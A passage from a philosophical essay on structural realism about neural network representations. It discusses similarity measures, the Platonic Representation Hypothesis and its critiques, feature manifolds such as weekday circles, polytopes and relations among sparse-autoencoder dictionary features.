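the sum of all the squared hidden activations and all the squared outgoing weights.

Suppose the network has two outputs that copy the two units of the original toy layer. The sum is 4 + 2 = 6. After the stretch, with the first unit's outgoing weight cut to a third, the sum rises to 20 + 1.11, or about 21.1. The stretched network is therefore much more fragile, although it gives the same outputs. If the first layer can place the three inputs anywhere, the smallest possible sum is 5.46, and every network that achieves it has hidden distances of 1.41, 0.89 and 0.89. In general, the hidden activations of the most robust networks differ only by rotations and reflections, so they all have the same similarity table.

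This is the kind of reason Weyl wanted for choosing a group of transformations. But minimising the total size of the weights also gives a unique table, usually a different one, so stability settles the distances only once we know what has to be stable. The proof covers only linear networks, though experiments on ReLU digit classifiers gave similar results. Braun and colleagues rescaled units, added useless ones or duplicated existing ones without changing the output, and the modified networks lost accuracy faster than the originals when noise was added to the weights.

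Distances also have some explanatory successes. In *Shared Representations in Brains and Models Reveal a Two-Route Cortical Organization*, Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla (2025) analysed brain scans of eight people who viewed thousands of natural scenes. For each brain region, they used RSA to compare different people's dissimilarity tables. They found one route specialised for the layout of scenes and another for people and animals. The tables of vision models matched both routes, while those of language models mainly matched the second. The same areas stood out in two other datasets, but the full division into two routes appeared only when the images were rich in scenes and social content. A researcher who wanted to know what a later brain region could decode might still reasonably prefer linear structure.

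The theorems that Yamins and Nayebi prove in *Contravariance Theory* suggest that the choice may hardly matter. If a task is hard enough and networks have no spare units, networks that match on the loosest measure, performance on the task, also match on the strictest, which compares individual units. The elephant network had plenty of spare capacity, so it isn't a counterexample. But even when the units match perfectly, the distances between activations can differ, because the theorem for ReLU networks allows each unit to be a different multiple of its counterpart, as in the stretched toy layer.

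### Accepting several structures

The philosopher David Glick thinks that structural realists should stop looking for a unique structure. His example in *The Ontology of Quantum Field Theory* (2016) is quantum fields, which physicists describe with several mathematical representations that are not equivalent by the usual standard. One suits an observer who moves steadily through empty space and detects no particles, while another suits an accelerating observer, who would detect many. No structure-preserving map connects the two, so a structural realist seems to need to know which one has the structure of the world. Glick answers that every theory captures the world's structure only approximately and incompletely, so both representations may get part of it right. In *Pluralist Structural Realism* (2019), he argues that this extends the structuralist reply to the pessimistic induction, so that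 it covers rival theories at a single time as well as successive ones.

Pluralism is easier to accept for networks than for quantum fields. Dennett pointed out that one set of data can contain several real patterns that seem incompatible, but Glick doubts that this helps with fundamental physics, which may have no underlying data to contain the patterns. A network does have underlying data in its activations and weights. Most of the candidate structures are also compatible with one another, because the full table of distances determines the nearest neighbours, the thresholds at which pieces merge and the information available to linear readouts. Only causal structure also depends on the rest of the network.

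The epistemic view is compatible with this pluralism. Glick notes that an epistemic structural realist can posit an underlying, non-structural reality that supports several structures at once. In a network, this reality would be a set of feature directions that underlie the distances, the readouts and the causal effects. But pluralism weakens the claim that we can know only the structure. If structure means what CCA preserves, the claim is false, because researchers can also compute the distances. If it means every relation that researchers can measure, including effects on later layers, the claim may be true, but then much of what a feature realist wants to know is knowable.

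This is a bigger problem for the ontic view, because on its dependence form different relations can yield different features. Suppose a structuralist takes the features to be the directions along which activations vary most. In the original toy layer, the leading direction is (1, −1). Stretching the layer turns this direction into (3, −1), about 18 degrees from the first axis, but the stretched layer's own leading direction is about 10 degrees from that axis. If distances exist, each layer has a definite leading direction, whereas if only linear relations exist, the two layers have the same structure and there is no fact about which direction varies most. An ontic structuralist cannot treat both structures as fundamental without saying whether that fact exists.

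Glick's appeal to approximation is little help here, since a computer can calculate the distances between activation vectors as precisely as anyone needs. Ontic structural realism also still lacks a precise metaphysical account of structure, according to Hamlin's *The universal theory of structure* (2025). An ontic structuralist could count the most detailed structure, including the weights, as the real one and treat the other candidates as partial descriptions of it. But that structure includes causal relations that may favour particular directions, so the structuralist could no longer dismiss features on the grounds that the table of similarities does not pick them out.

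## Which structure independently trained networks share

Worrall trusted the equations that survived the change from Fresnel's theory of light to Maxwell's. A structuralist about networks could similarly trust the relations between representations that reappear when someone trains a different network. Distances and nearest neighbours are candidates, but researchers who have compared them across many models disagree about which reappear.

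### The Platonic hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that networks trained with different objectives, data and modalities (kinds of input, such as images or text) are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things outside. The training data correspond to the shadows, and the hypothesis is that better models represent more of the reality that produces the data.

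Huh and colleagues measured the nearest-neighbour overlap between pairs of networks. For each input, they found its k nearest neighbours in each network and calculated the share that appeared in both lists. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks were more similar to each other. To compare vision with language, they gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models. Language models that predicted text better also matched the vision models better, but the overlap only reached 0.16 out of 1. They left open whether the remaining difference was noise or real disagreement.

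They also proved that convergence would happen in an idealised world, where every picture or phrase corresponds to exactly one event. The proof concerns networks that learn to tell observations that occur close together from random pairs. At the best solution, the inner product of the activation vectors for a and b is, up to a constant,

log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))],

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together and P(a)P(b) is what it would be by chance. If thunder occurs near lightning four times as often as chance predicts, the inner product is log 4, or about 1.39. These probabilities are the same for pictures of the events as for descriptions of them, so a vision network and a language network would end up with the same table of inner products.

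Real observations leave out information. Huh and colleagues note that words cannot fully convey a total solar eclipse and that a belief in freedom of speech is hard to photograph. More detailed captions improved the match between the representations of vision and language models.

### How unrelated networks can look alike

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that larger models score as more similar partly by chance. One reason is width. When activation vectors have many dimensions and the sample of inputs is small, some directions in one cloud line up with directions in the other by accident. If we pair the inputs at random, the expected linear CKA is

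√(D₁D₂) / (n − 1),

according to Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, where n is the number of inputs and D₁ and D₂ are the effective numbers of dimensions. With 1,024 inputs and 100 effective dimensions in each network, unrelated networks score about 0.10. If one of them has 400 effective dimensions instead, they score about 0.20.

The other reason is depth. Huh and colleagues compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and kept the highest score. A vision model with 12 layers and a language model with 24 have 288 pairs of layers that could produce a high score, and doubling the language model's depth raises the number to 576.

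Nearest-neighbour overlap is less affected by network width. If two networks are unrelated, each of an input's k nearest neighbours in one network has a k/(n − 1) chance of being among that input's k nearest neighbours in the other, where n is the number of inputs. With k = 10 and n = 1,024, the chance level is 10/1,023, or about 0.0098, regardless of width. An overlap of 0.16 is about sixteen times that, although choosing the best pair of layers raises the chance level somewhat.

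Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects with a procedure they call null calibration:

1. Match each caption to its picture, compute the similarity for every pair of layers, and keep the highest score, s.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each goes with a random picture, using the same shuffle for every layer, and again keep the highest score.
3. Repeat the shuffling, for example 200 times, and sort all 201 scores, including s.
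4. Take the 191st score from the bottom as the threshold, c. Unrelated models would exceed it at most 5% of the time.
5. If s is above c, report (s − c)/(1 − c). Otherwise report zero.

Suppose a small model scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25, and a large one scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.375. Both have a calibrated score of 0.20, so the large model's apparent advantage is due to chance.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between linear CKA and the language model's performance fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance it fell from 0.89 to 0.39, but for nearest-neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85. Distances between close inputs did not match either, since CKA with a narrow Gaussian kernel showed no alignment after calibration. They concluded that global convergence largely disappears, but that networks do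 converge on which inputs are neighbours. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, which is weaker than the Platonic one because networks with the same distances must have the same neighbours, but not the other way round.

### Neighbours, trees and distances

You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, object that this comparison changes two things at once. Nearest-neighbour overlap is local and depends only on which inputs are related. CKA is global and also depends on how strongly they are related. You and colleagues therefore tested all four combinations:

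| | Which inputs are related | How far apart they are |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Shared nearest neighbours | Shared neighbours, weighted by how well the distances agree |
| Global | Shared edges of the spanning trees | Shared edges, weighted by how well the lengths agree |

A minimum spanning tree connects all n inputs with n − 1 edges of the smallest possible total length. Its edges are the links at which separate pieces merge in persistent homology. The overlap between two networks is the number of edges their trees share, divided by n − 1. In the toy layer with activation vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the tree joins the third input to each of the others. Stretching the first axis by a factor of three makes one edge three times as long but leaves the same inputs connected, so the overlap is 1.

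To bring in distance, You and colleagues first put both networks' distances on a common scale. A shared edge with lengths a and b in the two networks then counts for

exp(−|log(a/b)| / τ),

where a smaller τ makes the test stricter. If the lengths differ by 10%, the edge counts for 0.91 when τ is 1, 0.39 when τ is 0.1 and less than 0.0001 when τ is 0.01.

All 204 pairs of models agreed better than chance on both neighbours and trees, and larger models generally agreed more. At τ = 1, the average scores were 85.6% of their original value for neighbours and 83.0% for trees, but at the stricter τ = 0.01 both were below 6%. A stricter test is bound to lower the scores, so the drop alone is little evidence about convergence. Larger models also lost much of their advantage at both scales as the test became stricter, which is more informative. Even so, the scores at τ = 1 suggest that the two lengths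 of a shared edge typically differ by about 17%, so the networks roughly agree on these distances.

Both papers find that networks are more alike in which inputs they place near each other than in the distances between those inputs. Gröger and colleagues limit convergence to local neighbourhoods, whereas You and colleagues think it extends to a global structure, the tree that connects the whole set of inputs.

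Shi and colleagues give reasons to doubt both conclusions. A minimum spanning tree always contains the edge between each input and its nearest neighbour, because that is the shortest way to attach the input to the rest. These edges made up about 88% of the edges that vision and language models shared, so tree overlap again mostly measures local agreement. The remaining edges matched more often than chance in nearly every pair of models, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that these edges matched better in larger models.

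They also found that the pair of layers with the highest chance score tends to determine the calibration threshold, even if the best real match is between other layers. In the LLaMA-1 family, calibrating the best score changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. When they fixed the layers in advance, at the middle or the end of the networks, calibration did not reverse the trend in any of the four families they tested. These results are fragile too, because there were only three sizes of LLaMA-1 and preprocessing could reverse a trend. At the middle layers of the BLOOMZ family, both CKA and neighbour overlap rose with model size when they clipped extreme activations, and fell when they did not. Shi and colleagues conclude that global convergence "remains open".

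### Agreement within and across modalities

Nearest-neighbour overlap also depends on how many inputs are in the collection. With 1,024 inputs, an input's ten nearest neighbours are the nearest 1% and may have little in common with it. In a larger collection, the nearest neighbours of a car might be cars in the same pose in a vision model, but captions about the same make of car in a language model.

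Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, compared one vision model and one language model on collections of up to 15 million items. As the collection grew, the overlap between the two models' ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The overlap stayed stable when they compared the nearest 1% of the collection instead. This suggests that vision and language models agree on broad categories but not on fine distinctions. Koepke and colleagues also found that, among recent language models, those that do better on reasoning benchmarks no longer match vision models more closely.

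Networks of the same modality agree much more closely than networks of different modalities. Their neighbour overlap was still between 0.35 and 0.62 in the large collections. Two families of vision models had an RSA score of about 0.82, and six language models scored between 0.94 and 0.98 on how alike the captions within a category were. Agreement between vision and language models was 83–92% of the level among vision models when measured by CKA, but only 51–58% by RSA. The weak agreement on distances is therefore mainly between networks that learn from different kinds of data.

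Translation between networks is further evidence that geometry can be shared. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, studied text-embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. Their method, vec2vec, takes vectors that two models produced from different texts, with no information about which vectors have similar meanings. It learns to map both sets into a common space where another network cannot distinguish them. Training also requires that a vector translated and then translated back returns to its starting point, and that translation preserves the inner products between vectors.

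In batches of 8,192 new texts, the translated vector was closest to the correct one in 82–100% of cases, depending on the pair of models. A few pairs were so alike that they needed no translation. On medical records, which differed from the training texts, accuracy fell to 1% for one pair. Still, vec2vec could learn only from the shapes of the two clouds, so it would have failed if they had not been similar. A follow-up, *mini-vec2vec* (2025), uses linear transformations, which can rotate and stretch a cloud but not bend it.

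Koepke and colleagues also cite work in which an orthogonal map connects separately trained models that each handle both images and text. This is the best evidence that networks share the structure RSA and CKA measure, because an orthogonal map preserves every distance. It is consistent with the weak agreement between vision models and language models, since the models it connects were all trained on the same two modalities. Jha and colleagues likewise limit their hypothesis to networks with the same objective and modality.

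### From agreement to reality

The inference that a structure is real because networks converge on it resembles the no-miracles argument. If the structure were not in the world, it would be a strange coincidence for independent networks to arrive at it. But the networks often share a design and much of their training data, so they are not fully independent.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that language models with random weights were more similar to one another than trained models were, so some of the similarity must come from their architecture. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that three models of one general design had higher CKA scores with one another than with a model of another design, but nearest-neighbour overlap did not separate the two groups.

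A more general worry is that models trained on the same internet text could agree by learning its quirks. Adding more varied data helps only partly, because people decide what to photograph, build the instruments and write the captions. For example, Huh and colleagues found that colours have roughly the same arrangement whether a network learns them from images or from text, and that this arrangement resembles human colour perception. That could be due to the physics of light, or to cameras and colour words both being suited to human eyes.

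In Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026), Phillip Isola, a proponent of the Platonic hypothesis, replies that language and vision models align because "they're both shadows of the same world". According to the article, quirks of one dataset cannot easily explain agreement between models trained on different datasets, and agreement between text and image models is stronger evidence still. Shared data and a shared world partly overlap as explanations, since captions match pictures largely because people describe what they see. Alexei Efros, a co-author of *Back into Plato's Cave*, counters that the Wikipedia pictures and captions contained similar information by design, whereas much of what we encounter is hard to translate between the two.

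Isola's reply is most convincing for the agreement between vision and language networks, which is also the weakest and coarsest agreement. Networks agree most closely on distances when they share a modality, but then it is harder to rule out common design and common data as the cause. The evidence that convergence reflects the world is therefore better for broad categories than for detailed geometry.

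Even if a network's Gram matrix perfectly matched a table of how often events occur together, the matrix would describe the network and the table would describe the world. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that a statistical model of reality is not a representation, and so not the kind of thing representations could converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests a more modest reading, that networks converge on the statistics of whatever generates their observations.

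Suppose every photograph of a wolf in the training data has snow in it. Two networks might then both place wolves close to ski slopes. This similarity would really exist in both networks, although wolves are not much like ski slopes. A similarity that exists in only one network is just as real in that network. Convergence is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for realism about the structure of a particular network.

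### What convergence means for each view

Epistemic structural realists need a reason to favor distances over other relations. If their reason is Worrall's, that the structure is preserved when other things change, then the geometry that RSA and CKA measure may be the wrong structure to be a realist about. Different networks within one modality share much of that geometry, but image and text networks share little more than coarse groupings.

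Shi and colleagues' results imply that networks differ in which inputs they place closer together, and not just in the scale of their distances, as a structuralist might hope. They point out that any increasing function of the distances leaves every neighbour and every tree unchanged, though it can lower CKA. But when they fitted such functions to 136 pairs of vision and language models, the functions typically explained only about 0.1% more of the mismatch than a straight line did.

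Limiting the shared structure to neighbours and trees creates a problem for the dependence form of the ontic view, because the original and stretched toy layers have the same tree but different leading directions. An ontic structuralist could instead treat each network's own distances as fundamental, but could not then cite convergence across modalities as support.

Feature realists can explain these results by proposing that the networks share features but weight them differently, just as the stretched layer has the same two axes as the original but gives one of them more weight. Such networks would agree on many neighbours but on fewer distances, which is roughly what researchers have found. However, SVCCA largely ignores differences in weight, and Gröger and colleagues found that its scores also lost their upward trend after calibration. This counts against the explanation, unless the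 loss is another effect of calibrating the best score over all the layers.

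## Manifolds, polytopes and relations among dictionary features

Most participants in the dispute have so far assumed that if a network has features, they are directions. A direction suits a property that comes in degrees, such as how formal a text is. It suits the day of the week less well, because the days form a cycle and no day has more of the property than another. Language models represent many such properties on curves and surfaces in activation space, called feature manifolds. A structuralist may conclude that relations matter and individual features do not, while a feature realist may conclude only that some features need more than one direction.

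### What makes a feature multi-dimensional

Any two directions span a plane, so we need a way to tell a two-dimensional feature from two ordinary features side by side. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, define a feature as a function that gives each input in some set a vector of numbers. They call it reducible if we can rotate and shift its coordinates so that they split into two groups, a and b, that meet either of these conditions:

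- a and b are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a)p(b).
- The data fall into two separate parts, and b is zero throughout one of them.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it into statistically independent parts or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude illustrate the first kind of split, and a set of dog breeds with one axis for each breed illustrates the second.

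Real data never meet these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two scores. The separability index is the minimum mutual information between a and b over all rotations. For a two-dimensional feature, the mixture index is the largest share of the data that lies close to a single line. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

To find candidates, Engels and colleagues grouped dictionary entries with similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and scored the results. They had already noticed by eye that three groups from GPT-2 formed circles. Out of 1,000 groups, days of the week ranked 9th, years of the twentieth century 15th and months 28th. Another way of combining the scores put the months 105th, so the ranking narrows the search but is not conclusive. The researchers do not know why they found so few other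 interpretable groups.

They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of the 49 weekday prompts correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29. On the 144 month prompts, Mistral answered 125 correctly and Llama answered 143. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it answered only 8 weekday prompts and 10 month prompts correctly.

In the two larger models, Engels and colleagues moved the activations from one day's position on the circle to another's and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer did. When they tried other points in the plane, Mistral's answer depended on the point's angle. In Mistral, "very early" and "very late" on a given day also lay slightly towards the previous and the next day, respectively, so the circle represents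 more than seven separate values.

### Seven directions or two coordinates

Suppose the days lie exactly on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at an angle of zero and each day 51.4 degrees after the last. We can describe each activation vector by its two coordinates in the plane, or use a dictionary with one direction for each day.

| Day | Two coordinates | Seven-entry code |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | (1, 0) | 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 |
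| Tuesday | (0.62, 0.78) | 0 1 0 0 0 0 0 |
| Wednesday | (−0.22, 0.97) | 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 |
| Thursday | (−0.90, 0.43) | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 |
| Friday | (−0.90, −0.43) | 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 |
| Saturday | (−0.22, −0.97) | 0 0 0 0 0 1 0 |
| Sunday | (0.62, −0.78) | 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 |

The seven-entry code makes the day easy to identify, since one entry is active and its label names the day. But the codes for any two days are equally far apart, so they do not show that Tuesday is closer to Monday than Thursday is. To recover the order, we need the angles between the seven directions. The cosine similarity between two directions is 0.62 for days one apart, −0.22 for days two apart and −0.90 for days three apart.

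The two coordinates make the arithmetic easy. "Two days later" is a rotation of 102.9 degrees, which takes (x, y) to (−0.22x − 0.97y, 0.97x − 0.22y). The same rule takes Monday to Wednesday and Saturday to Monday, while the seven-entry code needs a separate rule for each day. However, neither coordinate means anything by itself. Tuesday and Sunday have the same first coordinate, and we could have placed Monday at any angle on the circle.

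The descriptions also differ for points between the days. Midnight between Monday and Tuesday would be at (0.90, 0.43), which the seven-entry code represents as 0.55 of Monday plus 0.55 of Tuesday. Someone reading the code might think the text mentioned both days faintly. The two coordinates show a single time at the usual distance from the centre.

No rotation makes the two coordinates independent. If one did, every value of one coordinate would occur with every value of the other, and the points would form a rectangular grid. The mixture test is less clear-cut because, if the days are equally common, a line through any two of the seven points contains two-sevenths of the data. Filling in the points between the days lowers this share and strengthens the case for a two-dimensional feature.

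### Distance along a curve

In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) prove that, under two assumptions, similarities between activation vectors can reveal distances along such a curve. They define a feature as a metric space, a set of values with a distance between every pair. The first assumption is that the values correspond one to one, and continuously, to activation vectors of length one. The second is that, for nearby values, cosine similarity falls smoothly as the squared distance between the values grows.

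For values a small distance d apart, the cosine similarity of their activation vectors u and v is then about 1 − cd², where c is a positive constant. Since u and v have length one,

‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos(u, v) ≈ 2cd².

Every short step along the curve is therefore √(2c) times the corresponding step in the feature, and the same ratio holds for long paths because they are sums of short steps. On the weekday circle, the path from Monday to Thursday is three times as long as the path from Monday to Tuesday, but the straight-line distance is only 2.25 times as great. RSA with Euclidean distance uses the straight-line distances, so it records the spacing of the days only indirectly.

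Modell and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-2's vectors for the years 1900 to 1999. The years lay along the curve in almost perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but recent years were further apart than early ones. The distances fitted well, with a correlation of 0.99, once they measured years by the logarithm of the time before 2019, when GPT-2 came out. On that scale, the gap from 1990 to 1999 is nearly five times the gap from 1900 to 1909. They chose this scale after the ordinary one failed, which makes the fit less impressive. The distances also fitted well for dates in an OpenAI text-embedding model, with a correlation of 0.97, but the evidence for colours was weaker. In the text embeddings, the match appeared only after they kept a few main dimensions, and the discarded ones often had clear structure too.

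### Counting characters

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues 2026, first published by Anthropic in October 2025) gives the most detailed account of how a model uses a manifold. It examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, places line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model receives tokens, not characters, so it has to compute how many characters the current line contains.

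Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activation vectors for each count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages lie on a twisting curve, and it takes six dimensions to account for 95% of their variation. A single direction therefore doesn't capture all of that variation, even though a linear readout predicts the count with an R² of 0.985. Deleting the six dimensions hurt the model's predictions substantially only where the next token was a line break. Moving the activations to a different count within the six dimensions changed whether the model broke the line.

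The curve is useful because the model has to compare the count with the line width, and attention compares vectors by their inner products. If each number were a position along one direction, the inner product would multiply them. A count of 40 on an 80-character line would then score 3,200 and a count of 50 on a 60-character line 3,000, although the second is much closer to the end of its line. With curves, an attention head can rotate one to line up with the other, so the inner product peaks when the count is slightly below the width. The directions for count and width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25 in the residual stream, but matching ones reach almost 1 after the head's rotation.

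A dictionary describes the same curve with ten entries. Each entry responds to a range of counts, and the ranges widen as the counts rise. Two or three neighbouring entries together reconstruct any point on the curve quite closely. Gurnee and colleagues regard the entries and the curve as two views of one object. They think describing the computation entry by entry adds needless complexity, which they call a "complexity tax". But they had tried to find the mechanism without a dictionary and failed, partly because they did not know which quantities to look for.

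### How dictionaries cut up a manifold

Sparsity can favor dictionaries that divide a curve into pieces. Suppose activation vectors are spread evenly around a circle centered at the origin. Four entries at right angles can reconstruct every point exactly if two can be active at once. If only one can be active, the average squared error is 18% of the vectors' squared length with four entries, 5% with eight and 0.6% with 24. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) reports that real autoencoders of these three sizes can slightly reduce their loss by tiling a circle, and warns that they may do so instead of learning rarer features.

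Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three ways a dictionary can represent a manifold. The dictionary captures the manifold if the same few entries are active all along it and span the space it occupies. It shatters the manifold if each entry covers its own stretch. Dilution is the intermediate case, in which many overlapping entries are active and no small group accounts for the whole manifold.

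Five types of autoencoder trained on Llama 3.1 8B mostly showed dilution. Rebuilding a manifold took many more dictionary entries than the manifold has dimensions. For calendar years, some entries responded to the last digit and so became active every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. For days of the week, the shape of the region each entry covered depended on the type of autoencoder, so the boundaries of these regions partly reflect the method.

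Bhalla and colleagues suggest that manifolds could also explain why autoencoders with different random seeds learn different entries. If eight entries tile an evenly filled circle, turning them all by ten degrees gives a different dictionary with exactly the same error, so no set of eight directions is the right one. Gerasimov and colleagues saw similar instability when they hid twenty real directions in a plane, so instability alone doesn't show whether there is a right set of directions to find.

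### Regions instead of directions

Another proposal takes polytopes, which are regions with flat sides, as the basic units instead of directions or curves. As long as no ReLU unit switches between off (zero) and on (positive), the network's output is a linear function of its input plus a constant. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018) proves that inputs which turn on the same units form a convex polytope.

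The network from the discussion of swapping has four such regions. Its two hidden units have incoming weights (1, −1) and (−1, 2) and outgoing weights 3 and −1.

| Units that are on | Output for input (x, y) | Effect of raising x by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 3x − 3y | +3 |
| Second only | x − 2y | +1 |
| Both | 4x − 5y | +4 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

The same direction therefore has a different effect in each region. Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* that the units of interpretation should be groups of neighbouring regions in which the network computes similar functions. They pointed out that scaling up a layer's activations, without changing their direction, could change an image classifier's answer from cougar to cheetah. An account based on directions alone does not specify the scale at which a direction's meaning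 changes.

Black and colleagues tested three predictions, with mixed results. First, small regions should each have one meaning. Most clusters of activations did, in both an image classifier and GPT-2, and grouping inputs by switching patterns alone also produced meaningful clusters. Second, there should be more boundaries per unit of distance between images of different classes than between images of the same class. The difference was small but significant, grew in later layers and did not appear in an untrained network. Third, a classifier's answer should change where boundaries are dense, but when they scaled activations up, the answer often changed where boundaries were sparse.

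*Interpreting neural networks through the polytope lens* reports directions in GPT-2 that kept largely the same meaning across many polytopes, and leaves open whether the polytope account is worth its extra complexity. The number of polytopes can grow exponentially with the number of units. A ReLU network with random weights has polytopes too, so their existence is not evidence of what a network has learned. In the forum discussion of the paper, one participant defends polytopes as relevant only to what a perfectly linear model cannot explain. Another answers that researchers who study directions never assumed the whole network was linear, only that the directions have meanings before and after each nonlinear step.

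Sparse autoencoders, which again use directions as their units, became the more common tool, but the idea of local units has survived in another form. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) models activation space as many overlapping Gaussian clouds. It describes each activation vector by a cloud's centre and the local directions in which the vector departs from that centre. These regions are defined by where the activations lie rather than by where neurons switch on or off. The method often steered the output of two language models better than sparse autoencoders did.

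### Patterns among dictionary entries

A list of directions leaves out how they relate, even where directions are good units. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, looked for patterns among the dictionary entries of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model. The best-known pattern is the parallelogram, in which the step from "man" to "woman" equals the step from "king" to "queen". Their first search of the dictionary found mostly noise. In the model's own activations for known word pairs, directions unrelated to meaning, such as word length, distorted the parallelograms. Removing these directions, using a method that finds the projection that best separates labelled groups, made the parallelograms much clearer. Such a method is bound to make the groups look tidier, so the result is weak evidence about the model and even weaker evidence about the dictionary entries.

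Their evidence for clusters is better. They grouped 16,000 entries by how often entries were active in the same stretch of text, ignoring their directions. One group specialised in code and mathematics, and its entries also pointed in similar directions. Shuffling the labels, or replacing the entries with random directions, almost eliminated this match between groups and directions. The match exceeded chance by 954 and 74 standard deviations, so it is not a coincidence. But some match would arise in any working autoencoder, because entries with similar directions tend to respond to the same activation vectors. An autoencoder trained on an untrained model would be a useful further control. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives another reason for caution, since its simple baselines matched fully trained autoencoders.

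At a finer scale, similarity of direction is a poor guide to which entries belong together. Bhalla and colleagues took three entries from each of three manifolds, which represent colours, days and temperature. Grouping the entries by their patterns of joint activity sorted them correctly, but grouping them by cosine similarity did not. This small test suggests that Engels and colleagues may have missed some manifolds by grouping entries with similar directions, because entries that cover distant parts of a circle can point in opposite directions.

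The third pattern concerns hierarchies. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) estimated a vector for each concept from a model's output vocabulary, after rescaling the space so that the vocabulary's vectors vary equally in every direction. They predicted that the vector for "animal" would be perpendicular to the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal", and that categories such as mammal, bird and fish would form the corners of a simplex, the generalisation of a triangle to more dimensions. They confirmed these predictions for more than 900 concepts.

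*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* found the same geometry when it repeated the analysis with nonsense categories made of unrelated words, and again with random, untrained vocabulary vectors. For example, suppose three token vectors u, v and w are perpendicular and of length one, and an invented category's vector is their average, m. Then m·u = m·m = 1/3, so m is perpendicular to u − m, whatever the tokens mean. Random vectors in the 2,048 dimensions of the tested model are also nearly perpendicular, and any few of them form a simplex. The paper calls these results "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces". This geometry is therefore not evidence that models represent hierarchies, though they may still do so.

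A sum of features may leave out some relations. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) gives the example of a duck sitting on a capybara. Adding a duck vector to a capybara vector gives the same result whichever animal is on top. A network could record the difference by applying one matrix, A, to the vector for the animal on top and another, B, to the vector for the one below. A dictionary would then contain two entries for "duck", one for each position, with nothing to indicate that they concern the same animal. Wattenberg and Viégas call such duplicates echo features. The matrices define how the two entries are related, so someone who knew them could sort the whole list into pairs. Wattenberg and Viégas present this as a possibility and do not claim that real networks work this way.

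### Larger features or only structure

Feature realists can reply that a manifold is itself a feature, so that a network has one feature for the day of the week, with values on a circle, instead of seven features for separate days. Engels and colleagues revise the superposition hypothesis in a similar way, treating each activation vector as a sum of a few irreducible features, each with its own small subspace nearly perpendicular to the others. If this is right, a network could still have a definite set of features, some of which dictionaries have split into several. The experiments on weekdays and character counts fit this reply well, since moving activations within one small subspace had a specific and predictable effect.

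The evidence counts against the claim that every feature is a direction, but it does not support the eliminative view that there are no features. It also gives structuralism some support. A metric space is a set of objects with a relation on them, which is what Frigg and Votsis mean by a structure. If the day of the week is a feature of this kind, Wednesday's point differs from the others in lying between Tuesday's and Thursday's. This is close to the moderate ontic view that objects exist but have only relational properties.

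Distances within the circle are not quite enough to identify a day, however. A regular seven-sided figure looks the same if we turn it by one day or reflect it, so there are fourteen ways to label its corners that preserve every distance between days. To say which corner is Wednesday, we have to mention the texts that produce it or the answers it leads to. The circles found in models are less regular, and Modell and colleagues found that the days also vary along a third dimension, which could remove some of the ambiguity. Numbers are an easier case, because a line of numbers with a definite start has no such symmetry. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) describes work by Hu and colleagues, who argue that stable relations constitute concepts and use numbers to demonstrate this.

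The realist also has to say where one manifold ends and another begins. Irreducibility is a matter of degree, and it depends on the texts as well as the network. For the same network, latitude and longitude would count as two features in texts about places spread evenly over a rectangular country, but as one in texts about towns along a road that runs north-east, where latitude predicts longitude. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of irreducibility is purely statistical. Experiments could help by showing whether later layers ever use one coordinate without the other.

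Evenly filled manifolds are a difficult case for the epistemic view. Two dictionaries may tile the same circle differently, but there is no hidden fact about which tiling is correct, so we are not ignorant of anything. This conclusion applies to how a manifold is tiled, not to the manifold itself. It also does not extend to a property such as being in French, which may well have its own direction.

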